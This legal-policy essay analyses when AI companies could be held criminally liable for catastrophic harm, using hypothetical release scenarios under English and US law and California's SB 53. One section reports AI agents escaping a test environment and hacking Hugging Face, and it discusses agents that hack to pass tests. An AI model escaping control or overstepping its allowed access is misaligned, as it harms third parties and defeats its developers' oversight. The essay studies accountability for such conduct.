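"Nothing" means the company is not guilty of a crime of recklessness. Victims could still sue for ordinary damages in every version, though they would probably have to prove negligence. Ryan Calo, a law professor quoted in Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, thinks American courts are unlikely to hold AI makers strictly liable under current law, at least if they see AI as socially useful.

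### Version A: the chief executive knew and decided

Here one person saw the danger and decided to go ahead, so there is no need to combine the knowledge of several people. Under the identification doctrine, the company could still escape liability, as Barclays did, if the board had kept the release decision for itself and never saw the forecast. Section 250 removes that way of escaping liability.

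Under the 2007 Act, the company would argue that a single bad decision is not a way of managing its activities. Prosecutors would reply that the company had received a specific warning, and that a well-run company doesn't pay researchers to forecast deaths and then let one person decide whether the forecast matters. Greenfeeds, whose workers drowned in a tanker of pig feed, was fined £2 million after the judge found that it had "simply ignored" repeated warnings, according to Kingsley Napley. To convict, jurors would still have to think the conduct exceptionally bad.

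In the United States, the 2 per cent figure is a bigger obstacle to liability than attribution. The Model Penal Code requires a "substantial" risk, and a 2 per cent risk may well qualify when so many lives are at stake. Massachusetts requires a high likelihood of harm, and California's punitive damages rule generally requires that the defendant knew dangerous consequences were probable. English public nuisance has no minimum probability. The company might therefore be convicted in London but not in Boston on the same forecast, although the chief executive's mind counts as the company's in both places.

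### Version B: was the head of safety guilty herself?

The head of safety knew of the forecast, but the chief executive made the decision without knowing of it. The identification doctrine doesn't combine one person's knowledge with the other's decision. The head of safety would be part of the company's directing mind only if the board had given her full discretion over whether models were safe to release, and in this version the chief executive had the final say.

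Section 250 depends on whether the head of safety committed a crime herself. For public nuisance, prosecutors would have to establish four things:

1. She was a senior manager. The government's notes give strategic compliance roles as an example, and a person who controls what leaders hear about the company's main product probably qualifies. A safety officer with three staff, whose advice the leaders routinely overrule, probably doesn't. The company's place of incorporation makes no difference, according to the law firm McDermott.
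2. She acted within her authority. Writing the summary was her job, and misusing the job doesn't take her outside it.
3. Her act caused the harm or the risk. She released nothing, but if the chief executive would have delayed after reading the warning, cutting it led to the release. In English law, another person's decision normally breaks the chain of causation only if it was free and informed, and the chief executive's was uninformed.
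4. She was reckless. If she believed the forecast and cut it to protect the launch date, she was aware of the risk and unreasonably took it. If she honestly thought the researchers had made a mistake, she wasn't reckless, though she may have been negligent.

The third point could give the company an odd defence. If the chief executive had released two earlier models despite similar warnings, the company could argue that the chief executive would have released this one too, so the head of safety's edit made no difference. That record of ignoring warnings would then let the company escape liability, but it would count heavily against the company under the 2007 Act, where jurors can consider attitudes that encouraged the failure.

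Prosecutors might prefer to accuse the head of safety of gross negligence manslaughter, because they would not have to prove that she believed the forecast. CPS's *Gross Negligence Manslaughter* lists the elements as a duty of care to the person who died, a negligent breach of it, causation, and negligence bad enough to be a crime. A court would have to decide whether somebody who edits reports owes a duty to patients she has never met. The risk of death must also have been serious and obvious, which is hard to say of a 2 per cent chance. The company could be guilty through her only if section 250 has brought this offence back for companies, and the law on that is unsettled. Travers Smith's example of such a case is a senior manager responsible for workplace safety, whose duty to the workers would be much easier to prove.

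Respondeat superior is simpler because rank doesn't matter. If a junior analyst had cut the warning, section 250 would not apply, but an American company could still be guilty if the analyst was reckless and acted partly to help the company. States that follow the Model Penal Code's narrower rule would require a high managerial agent, and the head of safety is much more likely than the analyst to qualify.

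If the head of safety honestly disbelieved the forecast, prosecutors might try to combine what the researchers knew with what the chief executive decided. Under the collective knowledge doctrine, the company would count as aware of the forecast, but nobody with the warning in mind chose to take the risk, because the researchers had tried to prevent the release and the chief executive thought there was nothing to worry about.

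Under the 2007 Act, the company would blame one dishonest employee and defend the rest of its system. Prosecutors would ask why one person could remove a warning about 1,000 deaths without anyone noticing. The company would have a good answer if its researchers could brief the board directly, but not if every safety report went through a single office.

In California, the victims' claim to punitive damages could be stronger in Version B than in Version A, provided they can show that the harm was probable enough. The head of safety could well be a managing agent if she decided in practice which risks were serious enough to delay a release. Conscious disregard also has to be "despicable", and jurors may apply that word more readily to someone who hid a warning than to a chief executive who read it and openly argued for going ahead.

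### Version C: knowing the pieces without seeing the danger

In Version C no single person was reckless. The first team knew about a fault with a 2 per cent chance of causing a failure, but not that hospitals depended on the model. A member of that team who thought there was 1 chance in 100 that anyone's life depended on the model would have put the chance of deaths at 1 in 5,000, a hundredth of the real figure. Members of the other two teams knew that hospitals were vulnerable, but had no reason to think the model would fail.

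Under the *Bank of New England* instruction, the company knows all three facts, which could be enough for some offences. If a statute required companies to report any known fault in software used by hospitals, combining what the first two teams knew would show that the company had a fault to report, as it did for the railroad that leaked diesel in Massachusetts. Recklessness still requires somebody to have had the risk in mind, and the people who approved this release thought the product was safe.

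The result could change if a vice-president knew that the teams never compared notes, realised that people might die as a result, and let this continue. Prosecutors could then rely on the vice-president's own recklessness and would not need to combine what different employees knew. A vice-president who knew only that the company was badly organised would not be reckless.

The 2007 Act is the only rule in the table that could convict the company in Version C, because its test is how senior management organised the work. Prosecutors would ask whose job it was to put together what the three teams knew, and it would damage the company's defence if nobody had that job. The company would reply that other AI developers worked the same way, and jurors could give that some weight.

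The company's own technology might undermine this reply. Perrier argues that a board has a weaker case when it pleads ignorance of something a quick search would have revealed than when finding it would have taken archivists months. He also estimates how reliable an AI search is by multiplying the chances that each step goes right. If a company's system finds the relevant documents 90 per cent of the time, draws the right conclusion from them 90 per cent of the time, and passes a correct conclusion through its final check 95 per cent of the time, it would identify the danger about 77 per cent of the time. That still wouldn't prove that anybody was aware of the danger. But a jury might expect a company that sells such systems to use one to look for dangers before supplying hospitals, and to give somebody that job.

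### Version D: leaders who preferred not to know

Wilful blindness is hard to apply in Version D, because the leaders could not have known that the hospitals would fail even if they had read the report. But prosecutors may not need it to prove a crime of recklessness. Recklessness requires awareness of a risk, and a person can be aware of a risk without knowing the details.

Suppose a leader thought it 75 per cent likely that the researchers had found a danger of this size. The leader was then aware of at least a 1.5 per cent chance of disaster, or 15 expected deaths, which is close to what the report would have shown. Choosing not to read the report barely changed how much risk the leader knowingly took.

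All of this depends on why the leaders made the arrangement. The arrangement would look suspicious if they had made it a week after an earlier alarming forecast, or if it covered safety reports but not equally long sales reports. It would look innocent if it applied to every technical document and a competent committee read the safety reports instead. The leaders also made the arrangement before the release, so prosecutors would have to prove that they still suspected something when they approved this model.

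The leaders' rank matters less than in Version B, because they include the people who approved the release. Under the identification doctrine, someone with the final say must have had the suspicion. Section 250 also covers a product chief who suspected the danger and pushed the release through, if doing so amounted to committing or assisting the offence.

Liability under the 2007 Act does not depend on motive. A company whose leaders have arranged not to hear about deadly risks is badly run, even if they only wanted to save time. In California, by contrast, leaders who never saw a figure could argue that they didn't know the consequences were probable. Jurors might find their conduct despicable and still not be sure that they had that knowledge.

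### When the AI system acts without instruction

An AI system can also cause harm by doing something nobody told it to do. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Slabe (2026) argues in *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm* that such conduct is criminal in substance but out of the law's reach. An AI system is not a legal person, and the American and English attribution rules both start with a human who has a guilty mind.

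This is a serious problem for some crimes but a smaller one for the example company. If its model had shut down the hospitals' systems on its own initiative, prosecutors could still charge the company over the decision to release it. Marjorie Knoller didn't tell her dogs to attack anyone, but the California courts could still ask whether she knew that taking them out endangered other people. Likewise, a jury could ask what the chief executive knew, on the day of release, about how the model might behave.

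Petrin (2026), in *AI Accountability from the Outside In*, thinks cases with nobody to blame are possible but rare, because harm by an AI system usually traces back to failures in its design, training, testing or supervision. He sees two narrow gaps. In one, everyone took reasonable care and the harm was unforeseeable. The researchers' forecast rules out this gap. In the other, the offence requires an intent or knowledge that no human had. Hacking offences often fall into this second gap, because they generally require someone to know that the access is unauthorised. If an AI system breaks into a network and no employee expected it to, the company may have been careless without anyone committing a hacking offence.

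Mihailis Diamantis has proposed closing the second gap by treating a firm's AI like an employee. If the firm controls the system and benefits from what it does, the system's conduct would count as the firm's. American law could then apply respondeat superior to AI systems without creating a new offence. Slabe calls this "an elegant repair" but objects that a company's precautions would not affect its guilt. He also doubts that prosecutors could easily prove a mental state, which Diamantis would infer from a pattern of harmful conduct.

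That second objection is particularly strong for catastrophes. A customer-service system that misleads 10,000 people leaves a pattern, but a model that causes one hospital failure may not. Prosecutors could look for similar behaviour in tests before the release, but the company's response to those tests would be better evidence of its guilt than any mental state inferred in the model. Petrin adds that courts would struggle to decide whether an AI system had acted within the scope of its tasks. An agent that hacks another company to pass a test arguably pursues its assigned goal by forbidden means, as the purchasing agent in the *Hilton* case did.

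Slabe would create a new offence instead, modelled on the British offence of failing to prevent fraud. Prosecutors would have to prove that an AI system caused harm above a set threshold, and that the defendant had developed and deployed the system. Using a system internally would count as deploying it. The company would then be guilty unless it proved that it had taken reasonable precautions and exercised due diligence. Prosecutors would not need to prove that the AI system or any employee had a guilty mind.

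The example company would probably fail to prove this defence in Version A, where it skipped the tests, and in Version D. It would have some chance in Version B if it could show that its reporting system was sound and that the head of safety had deceived everyone. The outcome in Version C would depend on whether a reasonable developer would have combined the three teams' information. These results are close to those under the 2007 Act, but prosecutors would not have to prove a duty of care or senior management's role, and the offence could cover harm other than death.

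Slabe accepts that this is in substance a negligence offence with the burden of proof reversed. A conviction would therefore not mean that the company had knowingly risked lives, and the offence's name and penalties should make that clear. Slabe defends the reversed burden as fair because the company holds the evidence about its own safeguards. Horder adds that a company should be allowed such a defence because it is always convicted for something another person did. That reason seems at least as good when an AI system did it.

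American law has some precedents. In 1943 and 1975 the Supreme Court upheld convictions of senior officers for their staff's violations without requiring proof that the officers had taken part or known. An officer could still argue that he had been powerless to prevent the violation. Congress has also made it a crime for a bank to wilfully fail to maintain an adequate anti-money-laundering programme, which TD Bank admitted doing in 2024. Both precedents concern tightly regulated industries, and the banking offence requires wilfulness, so a broad AI offence would go further than either.

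### Would California's reporting law make ignorance harder to plead?

The chief executive in Version B and the leaders in Version D rely on not having read the forecast. California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) requires the largest AI developers to pass certain warnings up to their leaders. It applies most fully to a company that has trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and whose group had revenue of over $500 million in the previous year.

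Such a company must give staff who assess or manage serious safety risks an anonymous way to report a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk. It must send monthly updates to the person who made the report. The Labor Code section that contains these duties, reproduced by FindLaw, also requires the company to share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors at least once a quarter.

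The definition of catastrophic risk may exclude the example altogether. It requires a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion of damage, in one incident. One thousand deaths is far above that threshold. But the incident must also involve the model doing one of a few listed things:

- giving expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
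- carrying out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

A model that stops working in a hospital does none of these. SB 53 would give the researchers no right to use its reporting channel if they feared only a breakdown, though other whistleblower laws might help them. It would give them that right if they feared that the model would attack the hospitals' systems on its own.

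Suppose it was. In Version B, the researchers might notice that their warning had disappeared from the summary and report this. The head of safety could no longer keep the news from the chief executive forever, but she might keep it back until the company had released the model. If the company shares reports exactly once a quarter, a report made at a random time waits about six weeks on average and up to three months. The researchers would also have to know what the summary left out, and many companies don't show researchers what their managers send to senior executives.

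Under Version D, a company does not have to share a report with an officer or director who is accused of wrongdoing in it. This is sensible, because accused executives should not investigate themselves. But oddly, if the researchers reported that the leaders had arranged not to hear from them, the company would not have to show those leaders the report. It would still have to show it to the other officers and directors, who could then no longer claim ignorance.

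SB 53 also bans any company policy that prevents these employees from telling a person with authority over them about such a danger, if they have reasonable cause to believe it exists. An arrangement that stopped researchers from telling their superiors could break that rule, though one that merely sent their reports to a committee might not. Either way, a leader's ignoring the quarterly reports would be better evidence of a deliberate choice to avoid information than an unread email, because the law required the company to give the leader those reports.

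Other duties could expose the cut in Version B sooner. A large developer must publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments before or when it releases a new model. The head of safety would therefore have to keep the forecast out of this public document as well as the chief executive's summary, and the law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The company must also publish and follow a framework describing how it reviews such assessments before deciding to release a model.

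The maximum penalty is $1 million for each violation, and only the state's attorney general can sue for it. The indirect effect may matter more, because American courts often treat breaking a safety law as strong evidence of negligence, as van der Merwe and colleagues point out. None of these duties helps much in Version C. Employees can use the reporting channel only if they believe there is a danger, and nobody in Version C believed that.

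### Do these rules punish companies for looking?

Researchers who forecast a disaster create evidence against their employer. If a forecast helps to convict the company, its leaders may decide that it is safer not to employ forecasters. Jennifer Arlen, an American scholar of law and economics, analysed the general problem in *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability* (1994). When a company spends money on policing itself, it prevents some crimes but also makes the authorities more likely to detect the others. If the added risk of detection is large enough, holding companies liable for every employee's crime could lead them to spend less on policing.

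Arlen's argument about employees' crimes also applies to safety research. Suppose that hiring researchers halves the chance of a disaster, from 2 per cent to 1 per cent, because they find problems the company can fix. Suppose also that their forecasts raise the chance of a conviction after a disaster from 10 per cent to 60 per cent. The overall chance of a conviction then triples, from 0.2 per cent to 0.6 per cent, even though the company is safer.

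But the company would also have to pay damages if it was negligent, whether or not anyone had foreseen the harm. Assume it would be liable after any disaster. In this example, hiring researchers cuts its expected damages by 1 per cent of the full damages and raises its expected fine by 0.4 per cent of the full fine. Leaving aside their salaries, the researchers are worth having if the damages would be more than 40 per cent of the fine, which they almost certainly would be. A Chicago jury awarded more than $28 million to the family of one 737 MAX passenger, and at that rate 1,000 deaths would cost more than $28 billion. By comparison, PG&E's criminal sentence for the Camp Fire was $3.48 million.

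That reply has two weaknesses. First, damages can't deter a company from causing harm it could never afford to pay for, and judges sometimes limit liability they consider enormous, as van der Merwe and colleagues note. Second, the company pays the damages, while an executive convicted of a reckless crime may go to prison. Executives decide whether to hire researchers and what to ask them, and the risk of prison may lead them to decide quite differently.

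Another reply is that the forecast hurts the company only if it ignores the warning unreasonably. A company that reads the forecast, runs the tests and delays the release is less likely to cause a disaster, and has good evidence that it took care if one happens anyway. I find this persuasive for warnings that turn out to be right, but less reassuring for false alarms. If researchers write 50 warnings a year and leaders have good reasons to reject 49 of them, a prosecutor can still show a jury the one that came true. Leaders can protect themselves by recording why they rejected each warning, but some will find it easier to ask for warnings by telephone, which leaves no written record. Lawyers at the Red Lion Chambers discussion of section 250 worried that the new rule might make companies less transparent in their internal investigations.

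Courts could avoid that danger by refusing to admit internal forecasts as evidence, but then Version A, the clearest case of recklessness, would become one of the hardest to prove. Removing the advantage of not looking makes more sense. Companies have an incentive to stay ignorant when guilt depends on awareness, so the identification doctrine creates that incentive for every large company, with or without AI researchers. Under the 2007 Act, by contrast, jurors can hold a failure to look against the company, and SB 53 requires the largest developers to describe publicly how they assess catastrophic risks.

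Slabe's defence would go further, because a company could use its researchers' work as evidence that it had been careful. A company with no researchers would have little such evidence. But employing researchers would not be enough. In Version A, their report would be the best evidence against the defence, because in it they told the chief executive what to test for.
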